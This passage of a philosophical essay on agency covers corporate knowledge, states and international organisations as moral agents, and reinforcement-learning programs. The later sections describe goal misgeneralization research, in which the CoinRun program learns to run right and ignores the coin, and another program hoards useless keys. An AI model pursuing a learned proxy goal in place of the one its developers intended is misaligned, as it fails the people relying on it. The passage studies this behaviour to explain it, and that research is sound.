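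Cognitive capacity includes using information as well as gathering and holding it. If the lawyer had never learned the rule, the bank in this example would have behaved the same way. Her knowledge therefore doesn't help explain how the bank handled McDonough's withdrawals.

A bank may know something that none of its employees knows. Suppose one teller gives a customer $6,000 and another gives him $5,000 an hour later. Each enters the amount into a computer, which adds the two amounts and files a report. No employee knows that the customer took out $11,000, but the bank responded to that fact, and would not have filed the report if the second withdrawal had been $3,000. It seems reasonable to say that the bank knew. A bank's knowledge depends on whether something brings the information together where it can affect what the bank does.

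A bank could still exploit this by making sure that nothing in it ever put the pieces together. The trial judge gave the jurors another way to find that the bank had acted willfully, by asking whether it had consciously avoided learning about its obligations or had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to them. This is a better basis for blame than pretending that the bank had put the pieces together. The three passers-by who failed to free a man from a collapsed building had no organisation with which to choose a method, but the bank already had managers, manuals and auditors it could have used to find out what it needed to know.

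Later courts have often been wary of combining what different employees know. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out a jury's verdict that the contractor Science Applications International Corporation had made false claims for government money, because the trial judge had let jurors combine employees' knowledge. The court feared that jurors could have found guilty knowledge by combining innocent facts held by people who had never been in contact. In the same year the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that prosecutors could not convict the nursing-home company Life Care Centers of manslaughter by combining what several employees had known and done, if no single employee had been reckless. Courts have been more willing to combine knowledge than intentions. A company whose employees together have all the relevant facts may have been careless in failing to connect them, but it is much harder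 to argue that the company intended something none of its employees intended.

### Firms that don't hold together

Carol Rovane's theory of agency explains why it matters so much whether anything brings a company's information together. Rovane holds that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity. This means trying to resolve contradictions, accept what follows from one's beliefs, rank one's aims, and act on a judgement that takes everything into account. Pauer-Studer notes that Rovane ties this commitment to projects that need such unity. A person who wants to finish a degree, for example, can't decide what to do each morning without regard to what she decided the day before.

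Rovane thinks that several people can form one agent if they are committed to deliberating as one, and that a single human being can contain more than one agent. An agent's boundaries therefore need not match those of a human body. Likewise, a company isn't a single agent just because it is a single legal person.

The bank seems to have had the commitment but failed to meet it. Its memo and branch manual were attempts to tell the people who handled the cash what head office knew about the law. An agent can have a commitment without meeting it, so on Rovane's view the bank could be one agent that reasoned badly, as I did about the library.

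The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is a harder case. In 1989 it split into an accounting branch and a consulting branch, which then competed fiercely. In 2000 they separated, and the accountants set up a new consulting wing. Pauer-Studer describes the feud as a group agent acting in ways that made no sense given its aim of being a successful company. Rovane's view suggests a different description. If each branch planned carefully for its own success and neither tried to settle what would be best for the firm, then for most purposes there were two agents, and each acted sensibly. Strudler likewise thinks that a large company may contain several group agents, such as one in accounting and one in research. To test this, we could ask whether a board could weigh the branches' claims when they disagreed and make both follow its decision. If so, there was still some reason to speak of one agent,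 but not if the branches shared only a name.

If a bank's board kept the tellers and the lawyers apart so that nobody could connect the withdrawals with the law, we could hold the board responsible for that decision, however many agents the bank contained. We could do so even if the bank claimed that it was never a single agent that could have known about McDonough. Bhargava and Velasquez similarly say that people who set up a company to avoid blame are to blame for setting it up.

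## A state that is asked to keep the peace

When a court orders a bank to report large cash withdrawals, it is fairly clear who will have to do what. It is less clear when people demand that a state give up some of its weapons or stop a massacre in a neighbouring country. In 1986, when the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them, the philosopher Onora O'Neill asked in *Who Can Endeavour Peace?* who could do anything about the danger. Her title borrows a phrase from Thomas Hobbes, who thought everyone ought to "endeavour Peace" as long as there was some hope of obtaining it.

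### Finding someone to ask

O'Neill feared that philosophers writing about nuclear weapons could not convincingly identify "the most promising agents of change". This matters because a demand is useless unless we address it to something that can understand it and act on it. Missiles can't understand requests, and a schoolteacher who understands a request to reduce the number of missiles can only vote, march and write to newspapers.

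A president can do much more, but mainly because other people treat the president's decisions as those of the United States. The state itself has intelligence services to find out what its rivals are doing, advisers and committees to discuss how to respond, and armed forces to carry out its decisions. O'Neill concluded that ethical reasoning could be accessible to institutions as well as people, and could guide what they do.

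A state's commitments continue when the individuals who act for it change. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy their countries' intermediate-range missiles. Reagan left office about a year later, and the United States went on destroying missiles until 1991. O'Neill describes "realists" about world affairs who think instead that all agents are individuals, some of whom act for states and must ignore ethical considerations when they do. We could explain the destruction of the missiles by listing what each official and soldier wanted, but the list would leave out the commitment they were all carrying out.

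O'Neill argues that ignorance, division and irrationality do not disqualify states from being agents, because we count human beings as agents although their rationality, knowledge, power, independence and unity are also limited. She distinguishes abstract theories, which leave out much that is true of their objects, from idealised theories, which add properties that the objects lack or have only in part. A theory of shopping that ignores the colour of shoppers' hair is abstract, while one that assumes they know every price in town is idealised. If only a perfectly informed and single-minded being could be an agent, no state or person would qualify.

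This argument sets a modest standard for agency but doesn't show that states meet it. A crowd also has limited knowledge and unity, yet it is not an agent.

### Erskine's five criteria

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, has tried to say what a group needs to be an agent. She starts from a worry much like O'Neill's. Kofi Annan, then secretary-general of the United Nations, said that "the international community" was guilty of sins of omission over the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which about 800,000 people died. Erskine objects that the international community seems incapable of acting as a single body. Blaming it doesn't identify who should have done what, which makes it harder to do better next time.

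Erskine (2014), in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*, lists five characteristics that make a group an institutional moral agent, which can bear duties and blame in its own right:

1. It has an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities.
2. It has a decision-making structure that can commit it to something other than what some or all of its members favour.
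3. It has ways of turning its decisions into action.
4. It has an identity over time.
5. It conceives of itself as a unit, so that it isn't just a group in the eyes of outsiders.

A group can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The second and third are meant to make a group capable of purposive action, but they don't require its decisions to depend on information. Taken literally, a society that decided everything by drawing lots would satisfy them. Erskine clearly wants more, since she also speaks of sophisticated capacities for deliberation.

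### One request to four bodies

Suppose an armed group keeps firing rockets across a border, and the targeted country's government asks the state where the group is based to stop the attacks.

A functioning state meets all five criteria. Its cabinet can send the army to the border even if several ministers and most people living there object. If the state promises to keep the army there for two years and then holds an election, its neighbour can expect the new government to keep the promise.

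Collins, in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, uses the United Kingdom to explain how millions of people can make up one agent. Its members are committed, at least tacitly, to going along with its decisions. Those decisions depend on what members do, such as voting and debating, but come from a process that differs from the way any member decides things for herself. Members also carry out the decisions. For example, a biology teacher who doesn't believe in evolution might teach it because it is on the national curriculum. He is acting, but we can't explain his action without mentioning what the state decided.

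Collins doesn't count everybody in the country as a member in this sense. Small children and staunch anarchists are not committed to the state's decisions, and in a dictatorship ordinary citizens may not be members either. This partly answers Strudler's complaint that blaming Volkswagen means blaming the people who fitted the windshields, because we can blame a dictatorship for a war without implying that everyone who lived under it took part.

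Suppose a powerful neighbour has installed the government, as Japan did in Manchukuo in the 1930s. The puppet state has a flag, an army and a cabinet, which announces that it will not act against the armed group. If the ministers merely read out what the neighbour's ambassador sends them, the state is like the hollow robot with a hidden operator, and the request should go to the neighbour. But if the ministers had planned to stop the rockets and dropped the plan when the neighbour threatened to invade, their state did make a decision, though under duress, like a cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint. We can tell the two cases apart by asking what would happen if the neighbour lost interest. The threatened government would go back to its plan, while the other would wait for instructions.

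A third state takes orders from nobody but has very little to act with. Erskine (2001), in *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents*, discusses states that are "sovereign only in name", which Robert Jackson called quasi-states. Other countries recognise them, but they lack the means to govern effectively. This state's cabinet may have decided months ago to disarm the group, but it has only three hundred soldiers and no fuel for their trucks.

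If none of these states stops the rockets, the victims may turn to the United Nations. It is permanent, and its Security Council's decisions can bind even member states that had no vote on them. It is weakest on the third criterion, because it has no army of its own and must ask its members for troops. Erskine thinks it still qualifies, and that many other intergovernmental organisations do too, perhaps including NATO and the Arab League.

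She contrasts these with coalitions of the willing, groups of states that come together for a single crisis. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 included both the United States and Syria. Members bargain until they agree, but the coalition can't bind a member that disagrees, and it doesn't exist before the crisis it is supposed to have a duty to address. Erskine concludes that only its members can have duties. However, she adapts Held's argument about the passers-by who failed to free a trapped man. If no organisation will act and no state can succeed alone, each state may have a duty to help form a coalition. The argument may work even better for states, because there are often warning signs long before a genocide, while the passers-by had only minutes to organise.

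*Are "Coalitions of the Willing" Moral Agents?* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2014) defends the opposite view, using the example of the United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey forming a coalition to intervene in Syria and having to reach a consensus on military leadership. Collins sets the standard lower still, counting five friends at the beach as a group agent once they have talked and agreed on where to have lunch. But the agreement explains very little about what the friends, or the states, do if each follows the plan only as long as it suits them. Their claim to be a group agent is much stronger if they stick to the plan when they would rather not and have some way of revising it together, for example when the restaurant is closed.

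### Being unable and being prevented

Erskine argues that institutions need capacities for making decisions and acting on them, but that to have a particular duty they must also be in conditions that allow them to carry it out. She thinks quasi-states can have the capacities without the conditions. Similarly, a surgeon locked in a cellar can't operate until someone opens the door, but she has the skill to do it, which a baby doesn't.

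We can test whether a weak state is an agent by imagining that somebody supplies what it lacks. If the state with three hundred soldiers received fuel and reinforcements, and its institutions would use them to carry out the cabinet's decision, then it was already an agent. But if the ministries had closed and four militias each claimed to be the government, whoever reached the depot first would take the fuel, and no decision by the state would explain what happened next.

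This affects what we can ask of a state. The weak state has an excuse for not disarming the group, but it can still share what it knows and invite others to help. A country without a functioning government can't do even that. In *Agents of Justice*, O'Neill (2001) stresses how much other agents and agencies can contribute when states are weak. Still, the distinction between capacities and conditions is not sharp. A government that can't pay its clerks will eventually lose track of what is happening in its provinces, and it then lacks part of the capacity to decide as well as the means to act.

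The distinction also helps clarify Annan's complaint about Rwanda. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide, the Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there to about 270 people. The Council may have lacked the troops to stop the killing, since only its members could provide them, but the vote shows that it could make decisions.

A state might also be able to act but unable to respond to moral demands. None of Erskine's five criteria mentions morality, and a ruthless state could meet them all. Collins therefore adds that a moral agent must have procedures that let members put forward moral reasons, and the resources to deliberate about them. She compares a state without such procedures to a psychopath, rational but amoral, and suggests North Korea as a possible example. The rulers of such a state can still have a duty to change it.

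She says that an absolute monarchy may have only one member, the monarch, who decides differently as head of state than as a private individual. But she defines a collective agent as having at least two members, so this state doesn't qualify. That may be the right result, because if everything the state does depends on what one person wants, it is hard to see what counting the state as a second agent would add.

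### The embassy in Tehran

International lawyers can hold a state responsible without settling any of this. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. Under the Articles, a state is responsible when an act or omission breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it under international law. The Commission accepted that a state cannot act by itself, so the conduct is always that of human beings. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, from the head of government to a local police officer, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

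The occupation of the United States embassy in Tehran shows how attribution works. On 4 November 1979 militants overran the embassy and took its staff hostage. The United States sued Iran at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in May 1980. The judges did not attribute the attack itself to Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, had urged students to step up their attacks on the United States, but the judges thought this was too general to count as an instruction to seize the embassy.

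The judges nevertheless found that Iran had broken its obligations. Its officials knew that the embassy needed protection, had the means to protect it, and did nothing. In February they had responded promptly when another armed group seized the same building. Iranian leaders then endorsed the occupation, and on 17 November Khomeini decreed that it would continue until the United States handed over the former Shah. The judges held that this approval made the continuing occupation an act of the Iranian state and the militants its agents. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, which differs from the term's meaning in philosophy of action.

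The judges never had to ask whether Iran had beliefs or goals. That spared them the difficult question of who was making the country's decisions, since its prime minister had resigned two days after the attack. But the conduct they found does resemble agency. Iranian authorities had information and an available alternative, and from mid-November they kept the occupation going in pursuit of a goal. If they could have ended it, their position was much like that of Frankfurt's driver, who guides his coasting car by being ready to intervene.

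Other cases of attribution look nothing like agency. In 1914 two Mexican officers killed Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman, after he failed to give them the money they demanded. An arbitration commission later held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their position, and the 2001 Articles likewise cover officials who disobey their instructions. It was reasonable to make Mexico pay, but no goal or decision of Mexico's made any difference to what the officers did, so Mexico did not kill Caire in the sense that the officers did. A state can also accept responsibility for something private citizens did last year by adopting their conduct as its own, but nobody can perform an action by approving of it afterwards.

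### Actors and characters

In *Moral agents and legal persons*, Fleming (2017) distinguishes two theories of state responsibility that had developed in parallel. Most philosophers and scholars of international relations accept the agential theory, on which a state, like a person, can be responsible because it is a moral agent. Most international lawyers hold the functional theory, on which a state is a legal person that acts through individuals, as a client acts through an estate agent.

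Fleming argues that the functional theory helps explain why international law doesn't hold states criminally responsible. The judges at Nuremberg wrote that "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities." If states are moral agents like us, it is puzzling that they can't be criminally responsible too. Defenders of the agential theory could answer that there are practical reasons not to punish states, since the punishment would fall on people who did nothing wrong. O'Neill thinks people object to collective punishment because it punishes individuals, and that they don't always object to dissolving a harmful institution. So the absence of state crimes from international law gives the functional theory only a little support.

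The comparison with a client has its own weakness, because the client wants to sell her house and chooses the estate agent, whereas a state that can't act by itself can't choose anyone. Fleming's *The two faces of personhood* answers this problem by separating two things Hobbes meant by "person". A person can be someone who represents, like the estate agent or an actor on stage, or someone who is represented, like the client or the character the actor plays. On this reading, Hobbes's state is a person only in the second sense.

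A thing needs no abilities to be represented. Hobbes's examples include a bridge, a hospital and an idol. In *Reply to Critics by Sean Fleming (5)*, the sovereign is the actor, and the state has no will that could differ from the sovereign's. The authority to represent the state comes from its subjects. Hobbes thought they gave up nearly everything to the sovereign, but Fleming drops this idea. He thinks it is enough if a substantial number of them accept the government as legitimate, and that Argentina's last military regime probably met this standard, so its atrocities count as Argentina's. If only good governments could act for a state, a dictatorship's crimes could never be attributed to the state.

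Jerónimo Rilla objects that the state must have a will of its own, or we couldn't say that a ruler had represented it badly. Fleming replies that an actor can play Robin Hood badly, although Robin Hood has no will apart from the actor's. The audience can judge whether the performance is plausible. This seems right, and it means that Hobbesian personhood assumes very little. In *On Sean Fleming*, Rilla quotes a line from Fleming's book that calls the word "person" "ultimately dispensable".

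The theory works best for debts and treaties. Fleming argues that Poland and Ethiopia continued to exist for years after other countries annexed all their territory, because representatives still spoke and acted in their names. The theory also makes sense of a request that a state keep the peace. We address the request to the government, which acts in the state's name and can give the state obligations that outlast the government.

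But the comparison with the theatre doesn't fit many states. A functioning state regularly replaces its government under its own rules, whereas Robin Hood can't dismiss the actor who plays him. Fleming could reply that voters and judges do the replacing. They do, but they follow procedures that would exist even if other people held their positions, and those procedures help explain what the state does next. Fleming has shown that a state can be a person, and can owe compensation, without being an agent, but it doesn't follow that no state is an agent. An absolute monarchy may be little more than a character that the monarch plays, while a state with working courts, ministries and elections also meets the requirements for acting.

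### Shocked and grieving

Scholars of international relations have usually held that an international organisation is an agent only if it can act independently of what its member states want. Cupać (2025), in *Are international organizations agents in their own right?*, rejects this condition. She uses Margaret Gilbert's idea of a plural subject, which people form when they jointly commit to doing something as a body. If John and Alice decide to go shopping together, their joint commitment is not the sum of two private intentions, and it is the same whether both of them feel like going or neither does.

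Cupać applies this to the Security Council, whose resolutions all have the Council as their grammatical subject. In 2,431 resolutions adopted between 1949 and 2018, she found 146 different verbs describing what the Council does or feels. It decides, requests and condemns, but it is also shocked, outraged and grieving. Cupać argues that diplomats negotiating a draft implicitly ask one another whether they are ready to commit to these attitudes as the Council. The Council's agency therefore doesn't depend on its independence, as some theories imply it does.

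She is right about independence. When all the members of an admissions committee want the same candidate, the committee still admits that candidate. The verbs are harder to interpret, because every resolution follows the same template and would have the Council as its subject whether or not the Council was an agent. A shop can likewise put up a sign regretting any inconvenience without anyone feeling regret. Her account must also cover states that vote against a resolution and lose. Gilbert allows some commitments to derive from more basic ones, so Cupać could say that these states committed themselves to the Council's decisions when they joined the United Nations.

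The larger difficulty is that groups so easily count as plural subjects. John and Alice become one as soon as they agree to go shopping, and the bathers who formed a chain were one too. Neither group has to have a way of deciding what to do next in order to qualify.

The Council sometimes does much more than this. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council demanded the same day that Iraq withdraw. Four days later it imposed a trade embargo, and later that month it authorised navies to enforce it. In November it authorised member states to use force if Iraq had not left by 15 January. It kept the same goal and chose stronger means as the weaker ones failed, as we would expect an agent to do. But any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the later steps, and the United States was pressing hard for them. If the United States had lost interest in Kuwait that October, the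 Council would probably have stopped at the embargo.

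## A game-playing program and the goal it learned

A game-playing program can learn to get a high score without learning to pursue what its programmers were rewarding. Knowing which score they chose for it to increase therefore isn't enough to identify its goal. The Security Council's goal was easier to identify when it told Iraq to leave Kuwait, because anyone could read it in the Council's resolutions.

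In reinforcement learning, a program makes a move, observes the result and receives a number as its reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that it more often makes moves that lead to reward. The training doesn't specify which move would have been best. The program is trained to increase its total reward over a whole game, so it must also learn to make moves that bring no immediate reward but lead to positions where it can get more later.

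### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The program playing the game is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A computer generates the levels, so the program can practise on any number of them instead of memorising a few.

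Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on game levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After the network had learned to reach the coin reliably, they put the coin in random places. The network still got past the obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the network's skills carried over to the new levels but served the wrong goal.

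The program still collected many coins, because they often lay in its path. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a rerun with 100,000 training levels. When the coin could be anywhere, the trained program got it in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline program. The trained program may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

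### Coin, wall or right?

At least three goals would explain what the program did in training: getting the coin, reaching the wall, or going right. All three required the same moves and earned the same reward, so we could not tell which one it had just by watching it on the training levels. As with Larry's two reasons for going to the barber, we have to ask what would happen if the goals required different moves. Langosco and colleagues could test this directly. They moved the coin, and in another test they let the program pass through the end wall.

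| Goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Wall lets it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Has no reason to go through |
| Reach the wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Go right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Goes through |

The program reached the passable wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours the third goal.

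The program's network had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which helped to train the actor by estimating how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was in view. But the actor's moves took the character straight past that point. If the program had a goal, it was presumably the actor's, because the critic's estimates had no effect on the program's moves once training was over.

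Going right is an odd goal because it has no endpoint. Still, it makes sense to say that the program is directed at getting as far right as it can. It does so by running, jumping and dodging as the level requires, so it meets Bennett's unity condition better than a thermostat does.

A program can miss its programmers' goal and still have a goal. Langosco and colleagues showed this in a small grid, where they compared two explanations of a path, that something was heading for a particular square or that it was following a rule with no goal. The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 when the path led efficiently to where the goal used to be, but only 0.07 when the path got stuck.

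In another game, the program got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the numbers, half the keys were useless. The program still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, much as people sometimes keep accumulating money they have no use for.

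### What later work has found

A small change to the training levels can teach a program to go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that results improved greatly when 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1 per cent of training levels. A program that ignores it loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward, so training that gets within 1 per cent of the best possible score can leave the wrong goal in place. They propose training on the levels where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score.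 A program that ignored coins would then keep meeting levels where it missed the reward. They proved that a program that does nearly as well as possible under this kind of training can't go badly wrong on any level the training could have included. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

A learned goal can also depend on what the program learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 programs to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the programs again with a second object. They tested each program in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The goal a program learned in the first stage still influenced its choices after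 the second. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas a maze program that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

The programs' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of a program's choices, and used the scores to predict which object it would reach more often in other pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, although training had not rewarded consistency between pairs. It is reasonable to speak of preferences here because the programs chose consistently and also found their way to the objects through mazes they had never seen. Consistency alone would not be enough, since kitchen scales also rank objects consistently.

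### Stored values and plans

Programs that learn from reward can choose their moves in very different ways. Suppose a program starts each round in front of two doors. A red berry worth 10 points is behind the left door, and a blue one worth 6 is behind the right. Eating a berry ends the round.

A program that uses a method called Q-learning stores a value for each action in each situation, which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each move it works out a correction:

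correction = reward now + value of the best next move − value of the move just made

(We ignore the discount that programmers usually apply to later rewards.) At first all the values are zero. Eating the red berry a few times raises the value of eating it to 10. The next time the program goes through the left door it earns nothing, but the correction is 0 + 10 − 0 = 10, so the value of the left door rises too, giving that move credit for leading to the berry. The program ends up going left without storing any record of what is behind the door.

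A planning program keeps such a record. Butlin describes one called R-Max, which keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of how much reward each situation brings. It looks ahead a fixed number of steps and chooses the first action in the most rewarding sequence. Programmers call this kind of learning "model-based" and the first kind "model-free".

Both programs go left, but we can tell them apart with the devaluation test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats. We put each program directly into the red berry's room and let it learn that the berry now subtracts 10 points. Then we return it to the doors.

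The planner goes right at once, because its tables now show that the left door leads to a loss of 10 and the right door to a gain of 6. As *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* explains, a program with a model can adapt to a new goal without trial and error. The Q-learner has lowered the value of eating the red berry, but it goes left because the left door still has its old value of 10. After this move, the correction to that value is 0 − 10 − 10 = −20, so the Q-learner starts to learn its mistake even before it eats the berry. A tester should therefore look only at its first choice, or switch off its learning.

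The test also requires us to know which outcome the program is pursuing. We would learn little about the CoinRun program by devaluing the coin, because reaching the coin seems never to have been its goal.

### Does a program act for reasons?

Butlin counts both the planner and the Q-learner as agents, because both learn to choose moves for what those moves make possible later. A program that learns to label photographs is not an agent on this view, since its answers don't affect which photograph comes next. He still counts a program as an agent after engineers switch off its learning, as long as its earlier learning explains its moves. But he excludes a program trained to copy a reinforcement learner move by move. This exclusion has the same drawback as Dretske's appeal to history, since the copy might respond to every new level just as the original does.

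In a later article, Butlin made a stronger claim, but only about planners. According to Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Butlin argued that planners act for reasons, because they represent "facts which count in favour of their actions", given their goals, and act on those facts. The planner at the doors represents the fact that the right door leads to the blue berry, and goes right because of this. The Q-learner represents only that the right door is worth 6.

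Dung objects that this is just goal-directed control, which is less than acting for a reason. When I reach for a cup, my brain calculates the results of possible arm movements, but those calculations are not my reasons. Dung thinks a system has reasons of its own if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

The example of the arm shows that a calculation inside an agent need not supply the agent's reasons. It weakens Butlin's claim about the planner less, because the planner's calculation determines what the whole program does. The planner has something close to Davidson's primary reason, since it has a value for the outcome and information about how to get it. But nothing suggests that it recognises a reason as a reason, as O'Brien's child did when she left the apple alone. Butlin and Dung can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to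 call what the planner does acting for a reason.

### A test with a mouse

Several researchers have tried to devise a formal test for agency that applies equally to animals and machines. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn and might change his habits if his grass needed less water.

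Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is a 0.9 chance that cheese is on the right and a 0.1 chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

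So it should choose right. Now suppose we usually put the cheese on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left. We could also keep the cheese usually on the right, but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from the one it chose. It should then choose left to end up on the right. If it adapts to both changes, it was choosing its direction to get the cheese.

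A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. By their definition, then, the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. This fits Dretske's view that the engineer did the thinking. It also gives us a reason to use a slightly stricter test than the working one, which the thermostat passed even though its switching depends on the temperature and not on what the switching achieves.

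The same reasoning applies to most trained programs. Once engineers have switched off its learning, the CoinRun program can't adapt to a change in what its moves achieve, so Kenton and colleagues would not count it as an agent. But if the coins had always been on the left, training would presumably have produced a program that ran left, so the training process responds to where the coin is even though the program it produced does not. This helps to explain why people disagree about whether the program's goal is to get the coin, which was the purpose of the training, or to go right, which is what the program does.

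The definition seems too strict for a planner whose learning has been switched off. If we gave it a new table in which the doors had changed places, it would change its choice at once. It passes the test if we count this as making it aware of the change, but not if we count it as tampering.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think choices like this are unavoidable. They start from an account close to the one Barandiaran and colleagues gave for bacteria, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together, these choices form a reference frame.

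In CoinRun, we could draw the agent's boundary around the actor, around the actor and critic, or around the whole training process. Whether the program adapts depends on whether we count running and jumping in different places as adapting, or only a change in the rule that produces those moves. Kenton and colleagues say that the result of their test depends on which variables are in the causal model. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees would fit the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so we need some principle for ignoring such goals.

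Abel and colleagues are right that these choices matter, but go too far in calling them arbitrary. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we choose, it has a definite value. Some frames also let us predict more than others. If we describe the CoinRun program as seeking coins, we'll be wrong about what it does when the coin moves. Abel and colleagues allow that predictive power might be a principle for choosing frames, which would bring them close to Dennett's view that the intentional stance identifies real patterns.

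*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system. It proposes a condition based on how a system processes information:

Class I: output = gain × input

Class II: output = T(input), where the rule T is fixed but can draw on a memory of past inputs

Class III: output = T(input), where T itself changes in response to the system's own past outputs

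Each class also allows for some random noise. On this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. The paper puts the thermostat in Class I, although it also lists one common kind of thermostat under Class II. Its example of Class III is an electronic component that gradually adjusts its own sensitivity, which isn't enough to make the component an agent.

The condition is probably not necessary either. A planner with a fixed model can handle new goals and situations, and it would be strange if it stopped being an agent when we switched off its learning. The hierarchy also depends on a choice of frame too, so its classes are less objective than they look. In a Class III system, a further fixed rule determines how T changes. We could therefore count T as part of the system's memory and describe the whole system as one fixed rule with a larger memory, which would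 put it in Class II.

### What a versatile agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. A model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

They assume that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any one to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent always sees which situation it is in and doesn't choose at random. We can set it goals such as "reach A, then B" or "do either this or that". Let *n* be the largest number of steps in these goals. For each goal, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. From its choices alone, we can then estimate each true probability *P* with an error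 of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The mouse on the ice shows how the proof works. Suppose we want to know how slippery the ice is, and the mouse will pursue any goal we set. We tell it to try stepping right from the middle square 100 times. It can succeed either by arriving on the right at most 60 times or by arriving there more than 60 times, and its first move must show which it is going for. A competent mouse will choose "more than 60", because it should arrive about 75 times. If we repeat the experiment with higher numbers in place of 60, the mouse will change its choice at around 75, so we can estimate the probability of arriving as about 0.75. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.065, and with *n* = 1,001, at most about 0.02.

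Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this method on programs in an artificial environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every program failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the model became more accurate as the programs mastered longer goals.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, so that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one. The theorem shows that an agent as versatile as this needs information about what its actions bring about, but it doesn't show what form that information takes. Richens and colleagues say that the agent's choices encode the model, but that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. A look-up table with the right move for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions as well as a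 planner would. We could work out the probabilities from its entries, even though nothing inside it represented the ice.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that only have to achieve goals with their next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. The theorem doesn't apply to the CoinRun program either, because nobody can give it a new goal. To recover a model from an agent's choices, we have to know which goal it was pursuing when it made them. Even a versatile agent can be ignorant of rare events, because they make little difference to how often it succeeds.

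Some of the other restrictions were easier to remove. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their situation or choose partly at random. For agents that randomise, δ must be less than a half, and the model we can recover is less accurate. The paper also shows that an agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem required, though the number still grows exponentially with the length of the goals.

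## A language model that runs a shop

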